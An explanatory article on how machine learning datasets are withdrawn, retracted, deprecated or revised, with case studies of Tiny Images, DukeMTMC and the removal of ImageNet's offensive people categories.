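# Deprecating, retracting and versioning machine learning datasets

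## What it means to withdraw, deprecate or revise a dataset

A machine learning dataset is a fixed collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or rows of figures, that researchers use to train or test models. Many datasets also include labels, the answer or category someone has assigned to each example. Datasets tend to outlive the projects that produced them. Other researchers train models on them, publish scores against them and build new datasets from them, sometimes for decades. Over that time, people may come to judge some of the contents or labels wrong, harmful or out of date. The creators can then take the dataset down, remove part of it, release a new version or ask everyone to stop using it. No standard procedure governs these steps. Ciston (2025), in a guide for people who work with datasets, notes that much is left to the creators' discretion and warns that a dataset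 is not safe to use merely because nobody has deprecated it.

### How people make and use a labelled dataset

Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, divide the work into requirements, design, implementation, evaluation, and distribution and maintenance. They describe these stages as a loop because teams usually discover flaws late and have to return to earlier stages.

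ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 nouns, is an example of the middle of that loop. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet's creators built it. They first chose the categories, then searched for each one on several image search engines, adding related terms and translating the queries into other languages to get more variety. Only about one in ten of the pictures that search engines returned at the time was correct, so the creators paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a target concept (Burmese cat, say), its dictionary definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate photographs, and clicked on every photograph that contained the target. A photograph entered ImageNet once enough workers agreed on it.

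In this procedure, annotators (the people who assign or check labels) could only accept or reject a category that somebody else had already picked. Nobody asked them what a photograph showed. Careful annotation therefore offers little protection against a bad category.

Agreement among annotators does not settle what is true either. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) discusses an attempt by other researchers to rebuild ImageNet by following its documented procedure, including using images from the same period. The new dataset differed statistically from the original. Most of the difference arose when the researchers combined several workers' answers into a single label, and different thresholds of agreement produced vastly different datasets. Paullada and colleagues conclude that annotation is interpretive work, and that a "gold" label, the field's term for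 the answer treated as correct, may not correspond to any single truth about what is in the picture.

Users usually split a released dataset into training, validation and test data. Ciston compares the training data to a study guide, the validation data (which developers use to compare designs) to practice tests, and the test data to the final exam. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output matches the labels. During testing, researchers count how often the output matches labels that were not used in training. The labels are the standard in both cases, so when a label is mistaken, a better answer from the model counts as an error.

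A benchmark is a dataset that many groups use as a common test. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that benchmarks are easier to retire than training data, because anyone can immediately run existing models on a new test, but replacing training data doesn't change a model already trained on the old set. People resist retiring benchmarks, they write, because a new test breaks the continuity of leaderboards, calls earlier claims into question and somewhat reduces the standing of the benchmark's developers.

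### WordNet and its synsets

The first step is choosing categories, and builders of large image datasets have often borrowed an existing list. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a database that links English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to sets of synonyms, called synsets, each of which stands for one concept. The noun synsets form a hierarchy through the relation "is a": a coffee table is a table, and a table is a piece of furniture. This gives dataset builders a ready-made catalogue of thousands of things to collect pictures of, each with a definition and a place in the hierarchy. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, as did Tiny Images, an earlier collection of very small pictures from the web. Yang and colleagues name other image and 3D-shape datasets that use parts of the same hierarchy.

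A dictionary has good reason to list insults, since readers may need to look them up. But when a dataset builder uses every noun as a search query and then as a label for the results, an insult becomes a category into which a model may sort a photographed person. Yang and colleagues report that users had found racial and sexual slurs among WordNet's synsets, and note that some entries, written in the last century, no longer suit a modern setting.

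### Four acts, and a confusion of names

Creators can withdraw, retract, deprecate or revise a dataset. Withdrawing a dataset means no longer distributing it. Retracting it means withdrawing it because of a fault in the data or in how someone collected them. Deprecating a dataset, or one of its versions or labels, means declaring that people should no longer use it, whether or not they can still download the files. Revising a dataset means replacing an earlier version with a changed one.

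A dataset's availability is separate from whether people should use it. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, discourage use of the Boston house prices dataset, but anyone can still download it. DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, was deleted by its creators in 2019. Researchers who had already downloaded it still had the data, but they would have found no explanation on its website of why they should stop using it.

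Published work seldom distinguishes the four. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed treatment of the subject, refers to "deprecating, or deleting" datasets in its abstract, but its table of deprecated datasets includes ImageNet, which remained in use after its creators removed some of its categories. Ciston defines "deprecated" as removed from public circulation. San Joaquin and colleagues use the word to mean only that people should avoid the benchmark when they evaluate models, and they call an update, which is a revision, "partial deprecation". *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) uses "withdraw", "retire" and "retraction" in one passage for what happened to Tiny Images. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan write of the "retraction" of DukeMTMC in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), but describe it as "taken down" in a blog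 post.

Some of this variation in wording is harmless, but it does harm when a word suggests that more has happened than has. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) says that withdrawn datasets, including DukeMTMC, "are not publicly available on the Internet anymore", but *Automating Ambiguity* reports that DukeMTMC remained widely available through file-sharing sites. "Withdrawn" can safely mean only that the creators have stopped distributing the dataset themselves.

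The term "retraction" also carries expectations from scientific publishing. Curty, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes retraction as a last-resort correction that most publishers have built into their workflows for articles but that remains rare for research datasets. Journals have developed watermarks and notices for retracted articles, so that a reader who finds the article also learns its status. Creators of machine learning datasets, however, have more often removed the files without posting a notice, so a reader may find neither the data nor its status.

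Revision looks the most orderly of the four. *SURGE* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of sentiment on social media over time, and it depends on posts that users may later delete. Its maintainers number each release and apply deletions in the next release rather than as they happen. Reproducing a published result requires the exact version used to obtain it, so the maintainers ask authors to cite the version number. This keeps old results checkable, but it also means that a revision does not deprecate the previous version unless somebody says so, and people who never update do not receive the corrections.

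### Why creators do it

Luccioni and colleagues sort the reasons for deprecating a dataset into four groups: technical, legal, social and organisational.

One technical reason to withdraw, deprecate or revise a dataset is contamination, where the same material appears in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorising it. A study of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of small labelled images, found that up to 10 per cent of the test images had duplicates in the training set. The researchers replaced the duplicates with new images and released the result under a new name, but many others kept using the original.

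Legal reasons to withdraw or revise a dataset can arise without any change in the data. IBM faced litigation over its face image dataset, Diversity in Faces, including a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law. A dataset may also be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, or lawful until a new law takes effect, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation did in 2018.

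Social reasons include problems with consent, privacy and offensive content, and the slurs in Tiny Images are the standard example. Organisational reasons arise when a grant ends or the only person who answered emails about the dataset takes another job. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that a team in this position may do better to deprecate a dataset conscientiously than to maintain it badly.

The groups are more useful for sorting reasons than for sorting cases, because creators may not give their real reason. According to the website of MegaFace, a face recognition dataset, the project had met its goals and upkeep would be an administrative burden. Those reasons are organisational and would make the removal an ordinary withdrawal. But the explanation seems to have appeared shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might violate the Illinois law. If the investigation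 prompted the decision, MegaFace was a retraction on legal grounds, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Luccioni and colleagues accept that creators who fear liability may have to be vague about their legal reasons, so any count based on public statements probably understates the legal group.

### Two kinds of moral label

Some labels carry a moral or social judgement about a person. Critics found the label "rape suspect" in Tiny Images, for example, which amounts to an accusation against whoever is in the picture. Luccioni and colleagues call such labels a clear form of representational harm, meaning harm done by how a system portrays a group or a person, and possibly defamation, since the people shown never agreed to appear.

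The other kind is a verdict on an act. The examples are usually short descriptions of conduct, which annotators mark as acceptable or wrong. If one entry reads "I went through my teenage daughter's messages without telling her" and four out of five annotators call it wrong, the dataset records "wrong" as the correct answer, and a model trained on it will tend to label similar cases the same way.

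Both kinds can go out of date even though the examples themselves do not change. A photograph of a bicycle from 1995 is still a picture of a bicycle. Ordinary vocabulary does age, but more mildly. Luccioni and colleagues observe that WordNet, which dates from the 1980s, has entries for "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" but none for "smartphone". A model that learns from such a list will lack newer concepts, but the old entries remain accurate.

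Whether a label for a person is acceptable depends on more than its accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe offensiveness as subjective and "constantly evolving, as terms develop new cultural context". They cite questionnaire research in which the perceived offensiveness of a swear word depended heavily on the dialogue around it and on the raters' gender and race. If people can disagree about a word today, the next generation can also judge it differently. A label that an annotator applied correctly by the dictionary of the day may therefore read as an insult ten years later.

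Moral labels can become outdated because opinions or circumstances change. Before face recognition tools were widely used, an annotator might reasonably not have objected to "I posted a photograph of a stranger on my website." Now that a single picture can be enough to identify someone, the same annotator might label the same sentence wrong without having changed any moral principle.

San Joaquin and colleagues include "semantic drift" in their criteria for deprecating a benchmark, meaning that the meaning of a task or its labels shifts as language and social conventions change. They don't specify how much drift is too much, which is the hard part for moral labels. Reviewers found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test for language models, but reviewers can check a question about viruses against a textbook. When a new panel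 of annotators disagrees with an old moral verdict, the reason is harder to establish. Opinion may have changed, or the first panel may have been unrepresentative. The first panel may also have been wrong about the ethics, in which case the label was already mistaken on the day of release. A label that was wrong from the start needs correction, but one that accurately recorded the opinion of its time may need only a date, provided that users treat it as a record of opinion and not as a guide to conduct.

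The two kinds also require different repairs. Creators can delete an insulting category and keep its photographs, either relabeled or unlabeled. A description of an act is in the dataset because of the verdict attached to it, so if that verdict no longer holds, creators have to replace it or drop the example.

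## Taking a whole dataset offline: Tiny Images and DukeMTMC

Taking down a whole dataset is the bluntest way to deal with a bad label. Its creators took down Tiny Images in June 2020, after two outside researchers found slurs among its categories. Duke University had taken down DukeMTMC a year earlier because the researchers had filmed people in a way that the university's ethics board had not approved. Nobody had objected to its labels. Both removals were retractions because a fault prompted each one, but users of one dataset learned much more than users of the other about what had gone wrong.

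### How 79 million images got their labels

In their 2008 article *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked whether a very large collection of images could make up for a very simple algorithm. To build the dataset, they took all 75,846 non-abstract nouns in WordNet and wrote a program to search for each one on seven image search engines, including Google, AltaVista and Flickr. The program ran for eight months and downloaded 97,245,098 images. Deleting blank images and duplicates under the same noun left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns. They capped each noun at 3,000 images to keep the collection time reasonable, and the average noun had 1,056.

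The program shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived, because the creators' hardware could not store so many at full size. The shrunken collection fitted on one hard disk.

A picture in Tiny Images got the label "chemist" because a search engine had returned it for that word. Nobody approved the labels one by one, as workers did for ImageNet. The creators checked a sample of 3,526 images by hand and found that label accuracy dropped after the hundredth search result and settled at about 44 per cent.

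The creators could tolerate wrong labels because of how they meant to use the data. To classify a new picture, their program found the 80 most similar images in the collection and counted each one as a vote for its own noun and for every broader noun above it in WordNet. A picture labelled "chemist" therefore also counted towards "scientist" and "person". Votes from wrong labels were scattered over thousands of unrelated nouns, while votes from correct labels added up at the level of "person" or "animal". This method found pictures of people about as well as a dedicated face detector that worked on high-resolution images.

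In such a scheme, a slur that WordNet lists under "person" is just another source of pictures of people, and the word never has to appear in an answer. But the creators released the nouns with the images, so any other developer could train a model to predict the nouns directly.

### What the audit examined

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined several image collections for offensive labels and for pictures taken or used without consent. Vinay Prabhu was chief scientist at a privacy start-up, and Abeba Birhane was a doctoral student at University College Dublin. They took most of their measurements on ImageNet. Their method for Tiny Images was much simpler. They listed the number of images for every noun and reported the counts for some offensive nouns. They also showed sample images for one of these nouns, a slur for Black people.

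That category held nearly 2,000 images, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Reporters who looked at the pictures found little connection between them and their labels. The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*, a news story of 1 July 2020, reports that the images labelled "whore" included a woman's headshot, a mother holding her baby beside Santa, a woman in a bikini and pornographic actresses.

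A count of images per noun shows that the labels existed and roughly how much material they covered, but not how many offensive pictures sat under harmless nouns. Prabhu and Birhane looked for such pictures in ImageNet. They ran a model that scores images for sexual content, averaged the scores for each of 1,000 categories, and used the results to narrow more than 1.3 million images down to about 7,000. The highest-scoring categories included bikinis, miniskirts and brassieres. Five volunteers then reviewed the 7,000 images by hand and unanimously identified 61 as voyeuristic, pornographic or otherwise showing exposed bodies.

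Later accounts have confused Tiny Images with ImageNet. VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a critical review that uses Tiny Images as a case study, attribute photographs taken up women's skirts to Tiny Images. In the July 2020 version of the audit, the hand-checked photographs of this kind come from ImageNet. Tiny Images did contain explicit pictures, such as the close-ups of genitals under a crude label that The Register describes, but nobody seems to have published a count of them.

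Prabhu and Birhane "strongly" recommended removing the offensive noun categories from Tiny Images, as ImageNet's creators had planned to do with theirs. They did not ask for the whole dataset to be withdrawn.

The offensive categories had been public for years. The creators ran a web page where visitors could browse a mosaic of the nouns, and in January 2009 users of the forum MetaFilter discussed it in a thread called *80 Million Tiny Images* (2009). One person's first click landed on "molester". Another found a long run of insults, from "moron" to "numskull", which also included "vegan" and "cigarette smoker". Others found sexual pictures. The users mostly joked about what they found, and nobody suggested telling the creators.

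Because of this history, Tiny Images is of limited use as an example of labels that go out of date. Between 2009 and 2020 people became more willing to treat slurs as a serious fault in a research dataset, but the ones in Tiny Images were already slurs, and unacceptable as labels, when the program searched for them.

### The letter of June 2020

After The Register contacted the creators about the audit, the creators removed both the dataset and the browsing page on 29 June 2020. Torralba told The Register that the laboratory had not known about the offensive material and should have screened it by hand. He said they had taken the dataset offline "so that the offending images and categories can be removed", which suggests they planned to release a corrected version.

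The same day, the three creators posted a letter on their laboratory's website announcing that they were formally withdrawing the dataset and would not put it back online. They acknowledged that the dataset contained derogatory categories and offensive images, blamed an automated procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet, and apologised to anyone affected. They asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and to delete any copies they had downloaded. As Luccioni and colleagues note, the creators also objected that the biased content conflicted with their values.

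The creators withdrew all of Tiny Images rather than repair it. The dataset has 80 million images, and at 32 by 32 pixels people may have trouble recognising what an image shows. The creators argued that inspection by hand, "even if feasible, will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed".

News reports from that week date the dataset to either 2006, when collection began, or 2008, when its creators published the full description. VentureBeat and Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* give 2006, while The Register and The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) give 2008. In a technical report dated 23 April 2007, *Tiny images* (2007), the creators described 73,454,453 images gathered over six months, so collection must have begun by October 2006. They presented a collection of 80 million at a workshop in October 2007, in a talk called *80 Million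 Tiny Images* (2007), and the journal article with the final figures followed in 2008.

The number of nouns also varies. Torralba told The Register that the dataset contained 53,464 nouns, but the Tiny Images paper gives 75,062. The smaller number matches the public mosaic. The MIT Alumni Association said the mosaic had one tile for each of 53,464 nouns and drew on 7,527,697 images. Prabhu and Birhane's list of categories in Tiny Images has 75,846 rows, the same as the number of nouns the creators originally searched for. The figure of 53,464 almost certainly describes the mosaic, so 75,062 is the better denominator for calculating the share of categories that were offensive.

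### Could the creators have repaired Tiny Images?

The creators were right that inspection could not guarantee a clean dataset, but the reasons they gave are weaker than they look.

Tiny Images was not too large to inspect. At one second per image, looking at all 79 million would take about 22,000 hours, or roughly twelve years for one full-time worker. ImageNet's creators had paid for more work than that. Only one in ten of their search results was correct, so workers probably looked at well over 100 million candidates to accept 14 million photographs. Prabhu and Birhane had used a model to pick out the categories most likely to contain sexual images, and the creators of Tiny Images could have started the same way to decide which images needed the most attention.

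The point about small images is hard to reconcile with experiments the creators ran before building the dataset, which tested how well people recognise pictures at different sizes. Six participants sorted photographs into fifteen kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and streets. With colour images of 32 by 32 pixels they got more than 80 per cent right, only 7 per cent below their performance at full resolution. In another test, four participants looked for cars in equally small pictures and missed about one in ten. Torralba and colleagues concluded that such images contain enough information for accurate recognition, and they justified using them on that basis.

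Still, finding a car you have been asked to look for is easier than noticing an offensive detail you did not expect. The creators also found that people identified the smallest objects almost entirely from context and could not recognise them when cropped out. If the dataset held 10,000 offensive images and reviewers missed one in ten, as the people looking for cars did, about 1,000 would remain. (The 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true number.) Reviewers could have checked doubtful cases at full size, because the creators had kept links to the original pictures, although many of the links had probably stopped working by 2020.

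But higher resolution would not have guaranteed that reviewers caught every offensive image either. A reviewer can't tell from a beach photograph, however sharp, whether the woman in it agreed to have it taken. Workers had approved ImageNet's photographs at ordinary sizes, and Prabhu and Birhane still found 61 that five people considered unacceptable. If a dataset had to be certifiably free of offensive images before anyone could distribute it, very few collections of web photographs could stay online.

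In the part of the letter that explains their decision, the creators also did not mention a simpler repair, which was to review the category names and delete the offensive ones. Reviewers could do this without having to recognise the tiny images. At five seconds per noun, one person could review all 75,062 in a little over 100 hours. Several people would need to do it, since they would disagree about some words, but the job would still take only weeks.

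Deleting the offensive nouns and their images would have removed very little of Tiny Images. ImageNet's creators had judged 1,593 of their categories for people potentially offensive. If Tiny Images had about as many offensive nouns, each with the average number of images, they would have accounted for around 1.7 million images, or 2 per cent of the dataset. This rough estimate may be too low, because one ImageNet category can cover several synonyms that Tiny Images treated as separate nouns, and some insults lie outside the part of WordNet that deals with people. But even if the true figure were three or four times higher, more than nine-tenths of the images would have remained.

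Deleting words would also have caused some errors. One of the pictures that the MetaFilter user found under "molester" showed a circuit board attached to a battery. Other users identified it as a prank device of that name, which makes an irritating beep every few minutes. Deleting the word would have removed this picture along with any photographs of people, though losing a few such pictures would hardly have harmed a collection of this size.

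The images that would have stayed in the dataset are a bigger problem. Pornographic pictures could be filed under any noun, because search engines returned so many images unrelated to the query. The creators had removed duplicates only within each noun, since they found it hard to detect copies across nouns. If a search engine had returned the same explicit photograph for a slur and for "woman", deleting the slur and its images would have left the copy under "woman".

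Relabelling the pictures instead of removing them would have run into the same problem. WordNet supplies the broader noun "person" as an obvious replacement for a slur, but The Register reported that one racist category contained photographs of monkeys as well as of Black people. Automatically relabelling the whole category would have labelled the monkeys "person", and the creators would have had to look at the pictures to avoid that.

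Consent is a further problem. Torralba and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of their images, or about 18 million, had people in them. Prabhu and Birhane's table of large image datasets lists zero consensual images for Tiny Images. Choosing better nouns would not address the lack of consent, and deleting the nouns for kinds of people would not remove everyone, since a person may also appear in a picture labelled "bicycle" or "street".

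The creators could have fixed most of the offensive labels with little effort, as Prabhu and Birhane had asked, but they could not have fixed the images with any confidence. Explicit images and missing consent are therefore stronger reasons for withdrawing the entire dataset than the offensive categories that made the news. A corrected release might also have given users too much reassurance. Prabhu and Birhane themselves warn that a quick fix can hide a problem and make people wrongly think it is solved.

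*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* concludes more broadly that even a small number of bad samples cancels the advantage of a very large dataset. This seems too strong. Losing 2 per cent of the images would have made almost no difference to a method that averaged over many noisy labels. The offensive categories raised concerns about harm to people, which a dataset can cause while remaining useful for research.

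### DukeMTMC and the MegaPixels investigation

One day in March 2014, eight cameras on Duke University's campus in North Carolina filmed students walking between classes. Each camera recorded 85 minutes of video, according to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), an article in the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. The researchers, from Duke and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy, released more than 2 million frames in 2016 as DukeMTMC, where MTMC stands for "multi-target, multi-camera". The dataset tested whether software could track many people as they moved from one camera's view to another's, so its labels marked which figures in the different videos were the same person.

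Most accounts put the number of people in DukeMTMC at about 2,000. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, notes that the researchers' original paper mentions 2,700, while their label file lists 1,812. Harvey also gives the total length of the video as over 14 hours, but eight cameras at 85 minutes each make a little over 11, and the start and stop times on the same page add up to less than 12.

Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace ran MegaPixels, a project that traced who used face recognition and surveillance datasets. They collected papers that cited DukeMTMC, checked whether each one had used the dataset, and mapped the papers by their authors' institutions. They found 143 verified citations from China, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and several companies that journalists had linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs,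 among them SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision. The US Department of Homeland Security, IBM and Microsoft also appear in papers that used the data.

A count of this kind can show that an organisation used the dataset in published research, but not that it put the results into a working surveillance system. It also misses anyone who downloaded the videos and published nothing. Michael Schoenfeld, a vice president of Duke, told The Duke Chronicle that the university had no way of knowing what people had done with the data.

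Harvey points out that these users were doing what the researchers had invited them to do. The stated aim of DukeMTMC was to speed up progress in tracking people across cameras, the US Army partly funded it, and in 2017 members of the team published a follow-up on analysing crowds for "surveillance and security applications". The objection to the dataset was therefore partly to its purpose.

In April 2019 a *Financial Times* investigation into Microsoft's face dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, also named DukeMTMC as one of the most popular datasets for recognising pedestrians. According to Schoenfeld, media reports led Duke's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, to look into the study. The board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that other researchers could obtain only on request. The team had instead filmed outdoors and put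 the videos on a public website. Schoenfeld wrote that Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019 because of this "significant deviation from the approved protocol" and had no plans to reopen it.

Harvey's page credits the MegaPixels report and the *Financial Times* for the removal. That is compatible with Duke's account, in which the press coverage prompted the inquiry, but the two give users different reasons to stop using the data. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, says DukeMTMC was criticised both for breaching the ethics board's terms and for its use in surveillance research. Duke's statement addresses the breach but does not say whether Duke considered surveillance research an acceptable use of a properly collected recording.

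Taking down the whole dataset made more sense for DukeMTMC than for Tiny Images. Duke could have restricted future downloads by putting the files behind a request form, but it could not correct the outdoor filming. That problem affected every frame, so Duke could not fix it by deleting part of the dataset, the way offensive categories could be deleted from Tiny Images.

Carlo Tomasi, the Duke professor who had supervised the work, apologised in June in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. He wrote that he had never worked on face recognition and had recorded the videos to study how objects move. He had believed he was following the board's rules, and had put posters at every entrance to the recording area with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked. This is weak evidence that people consented because,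 as the newspaper's reporters noted, it is unclear whether every passer-by saw the posters or understood them. Tomasi admitted both departures from the board's terms, said he had failed to consult the board at critical points, and took full responsibility.

He addressed the apology to the people he had recorded and to Duke, so a campus newspaper was a sensible place to publish it. But most of the people who still held the videos worked in other countries, and he did not tell them in the letter to stop using the data or to delete it. The dataset's website, where they would have looked first, was no longer online.

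### What creators told the people who had copies

Luccioni and colleagues compared the removals of DukeMTMC and Tiny Images with those of MegaFace, MS-Celeb-1M and HRT Transgender. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of more than 10 million face images of roughly 100,000 people. MegaPixels found that some of these supposed celebrities were private individuals, and that Microsoft had gathered the images from the internet without consent. HRT (hormone replacement therapy) Transgender was a list of links to YouTube videos of transgender people. *The Verge* reported that the people who made the videos never agreed to this use.

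The table sets out the notices, using Luccioni and colleagues' comparison and, for DukeMTMC, the two pieces in The Duke Chronicle.

| Dataset | Stated reason | Place of the notice | Instruction to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Offensive categories and images, which inspection could not reliably remove | Letter on the dataset's own web page | Stop using the dataset and delete all copies |
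| DukeMTMC | Outdoor filming and public release broke the ethics board's terms | Student newspaper; the dataset's website went offline without an explanation | None |
| MS-Celeb-1M | "The research challenge is over" | Microsoft's comment to the *Financial Times*; no explanation on the dataset's page | None |
| MegaFace | The project had met its goals, and maintenance would be a burden | Dataset's own website | None, beyond a statement that distribution had ended |
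| HRT Transgender | No clear reason; the lead researcher said that he had stopped giving access three years earlier and had only ever shared links | Researcher's comments to *The Verge*; the dataset's address returns an error | None |

Only the creators of Tiny Images told users what to do, and only they described the fault where someone looking for the data would find it. MegaFace's website also had a notice, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean that the data were sound and the project was finished. Microsoft's comment about MS-Celeb-1M could be read the same way. A researcher who accepted either explanation would have no reason to delete a copy.

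Duke openly acknowledged the fault but didn't put its explanation where the dataset's users would look for it. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the lack of a notice on a dataset's page also makes papers harder to review, because reviewers can't easily tell whether the creators still consider the data acceptable. It also leaves the status of derived datasets unclear. That uncertainty remained even for Tiny Images, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which other researchers had built from it, stayed in use.

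These five prominent cases all attracted critics or journalists, so they can't show how creators usually behave. Datasets that disappear without publicity may leave even less of a trace. An explicit request like the Tiny Images letter is clearly more informative than an error page, but the table covers only what creators wrote, not how many people complied, so it doesn't show that the letter worked better than silence. A simple comparison of later use would not isolate the effect of the notice either, because the datasets differ in age, size and purpose.

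The stated reason for a removal in 2026 also differed from the dataset's fault. Kaggle, an online repository where people share datasets, hosted face images that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke, and researchers had used them to train models to detect strokes. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that critics found the dataset included people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, along with stock photographs, politicians and film stars. It had no confirmed diagnoses. Months after the critics reported these problems, Kaggle removed the dataset for violating intellectual property rights.

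The copyright complaint may well have been justified, and it got the files taken down. But anyone who had already trained a model on them needed to know that the "stroke" labels were unreliable, and a copyright notice would give them no reason to doubt the model.

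## Removing categories from a dataset still in use: ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet's creators deleted the categories for people that they judged unsuitable, along with the photographs filed under them, and kept distributing the rest of the dataset. Tiny Images' creators had decided against this kind of repair. ImageNet once had 2,832 categories for people, and the official version now has 158. The team published its instructions and its counts, so outsiders can check much of what it did. They can also see that many developers still use the old list of categories.

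### How 2,832 kinds of people got in

ImageNet's builders wanted pictures for as many WordNet nouns as possible, and WordNet has a large branch of nouns under "person". The branch includes "nurse" and "trumpeter", but also "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac". According to Yang and colleagues, its categories contained about 8.3 per cent of ImageNet's pictures.

In 2009, ImageNet's builders tried to keep insults out by dropping every synset whose WordNet definition marked it as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". This only worked where a lexicographer had added such a warning. The filter let "traitor" through because WordNet's definition, someone who betrays his country by committing treason, is sound but contains none of the four words. Synsets also group synonyms, so a fairly mild phrase can bring cruder ones with it. One synset that got through the filter grouped "slovenly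 woman" with "slut" and "trollop".

Human checking did not keep categories like "kleptomaniac" out of ImageNet, although nobody can see from a photograph whether a person steals compulsively. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate images, and the system required more agreement among them for concepts that were harder to picture. But a category stayed in the dataset as long as some of its images passed, and with so many candidates some usually did. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing.

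Search engines made it easier for workers to agree by returning the most distinctive pictures for each word. A search for "Bahamian" mostly brought up people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers could easily agree on those pictures, so models trained on the category learned to recognise a costume.

Few researchers had reason to look at most of ImageNet's labels for people. Most used a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for the ImageNet Challenge, an annual object-recognition contest that ran until 2017. Only three of those categories are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

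### Crawford and Paglen's critique

The people categories became widely known in 2019 through Kate Crawford, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, and Trevor Paglen, an artist. Their essay *Excavating AI* described a child in sunglasses whom ImageNet classed as a "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane classed as a "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel classed as a "kleptomaniac".

They also built a website, ImageNet Roulette, to show what a model would learn from such labels. They trained the model only on the people categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the program drew a box round the face and printed the category the model had chosen. Some visitors got "woman" or "person" and others got something as specific as "microeconomist", according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), but many got racist labels. Ruiz (2019) wrote in *Leading online database to remove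 600,000 images* that white users tended to get absurd job descriptions, while people of colour reported getting slurs.

ImageNet Roulette is good evidence that someone could use ImageNet's labels to build a model that insults people, but not that anyone had put such a model to practical use. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects, and say they deliberately made the worst results visible.

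Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's main argument in "Excavating AI" would apply even if none of the labels were offensive. They write that a dataset of this kind assumes that a concept such as "debtor" has a fixed meaning, that all debtors share something visible, and that a program can find it by comparing enough pictures. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Deleting offensive terms would therefore not be enough, because "assistant professor" depends on the same assumptions as "loser".

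This argument is convincing for character, debt and academic rank, but weaker for categories such as "skier", where the photograph shows the activity even if the person doesn't think of herself as a skier. Yang and colleagues had made a similar distinction between categories that a photograph can show and those it can't, and they tried to measure it with their second filter.

### Eight months of "maintenance"

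In January 2019 Crawford and Paglen noticed that about 1.2 million photographs of people had stopped loading on ImageNet's website. Searches returned a message that the site was under maintenance. Visitors could still browse the category names and download the web addresses of the original pictures.

On 17 September, Yang and colleagues explained that they had been reviewing the people categories for a year and had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January during the review. They planned to remove 1,593 categories and 600,040 images.

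Ruiz noted that the announcement came five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition in Milan that drew attention to ImageNet, and her headline presents the removal as a result of the art project. Yang and colleagues maintain that they did the research independently. By their account, they began it in autumn 2018 and submitted it for peer review in August 2019, before ImageNet Roulette went viral. These dates support their claim about the research, but the publicity may still have influenced when they announced it.

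Crawford and Paglen welcomed the announcement as a first step, repeated their doubts about technical fixes, and said they would take ImageNet Roulette offline after 27 September.

### The first filter: offensive or sensitive names

For the first filter, Yang and colleagues recruited 12 graduate students from their department. The students came from four countries and included men, women and "a handful of racial groups". Each received a spreadsheet of synsets with their definitions and, without looking at photographs, entered 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe.

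A synset was offensive if it insulted people in any context, as a racial slur does, and sensitive if it could offend when applied wrongly. The instructions' examples of sensitive synsets were nationality ("Russian"), religion ("Christian"), politics ("Republican"), sex ("woman") and words with negative connotations, such as "thief" and "underling". Students could test a word for negative connotations by asking whether they would mind being called it. They also had to read the definitions, because a word like "lightweight" can mean a person of no importance or a wrestler in a certain weight class, and only the second meaning is safe.

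The procedure strongly favored removal. The instructions required a list of safe synsets with no mistakes, and students had to mark anything doubtful as sensitive or offensive. Every cell in the spreadsheet started at 0, so a synset that a student accidentally skipped would have counted as offensive.

Of the 2,832 synsets, the students marked 438 as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive. Yang and colleagues treated both groups as "unsafe". Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how offensive a word was on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues wanted only to decide whether to exclude a synset, so they counted anything above the bottom of such a scale as "unsafe".

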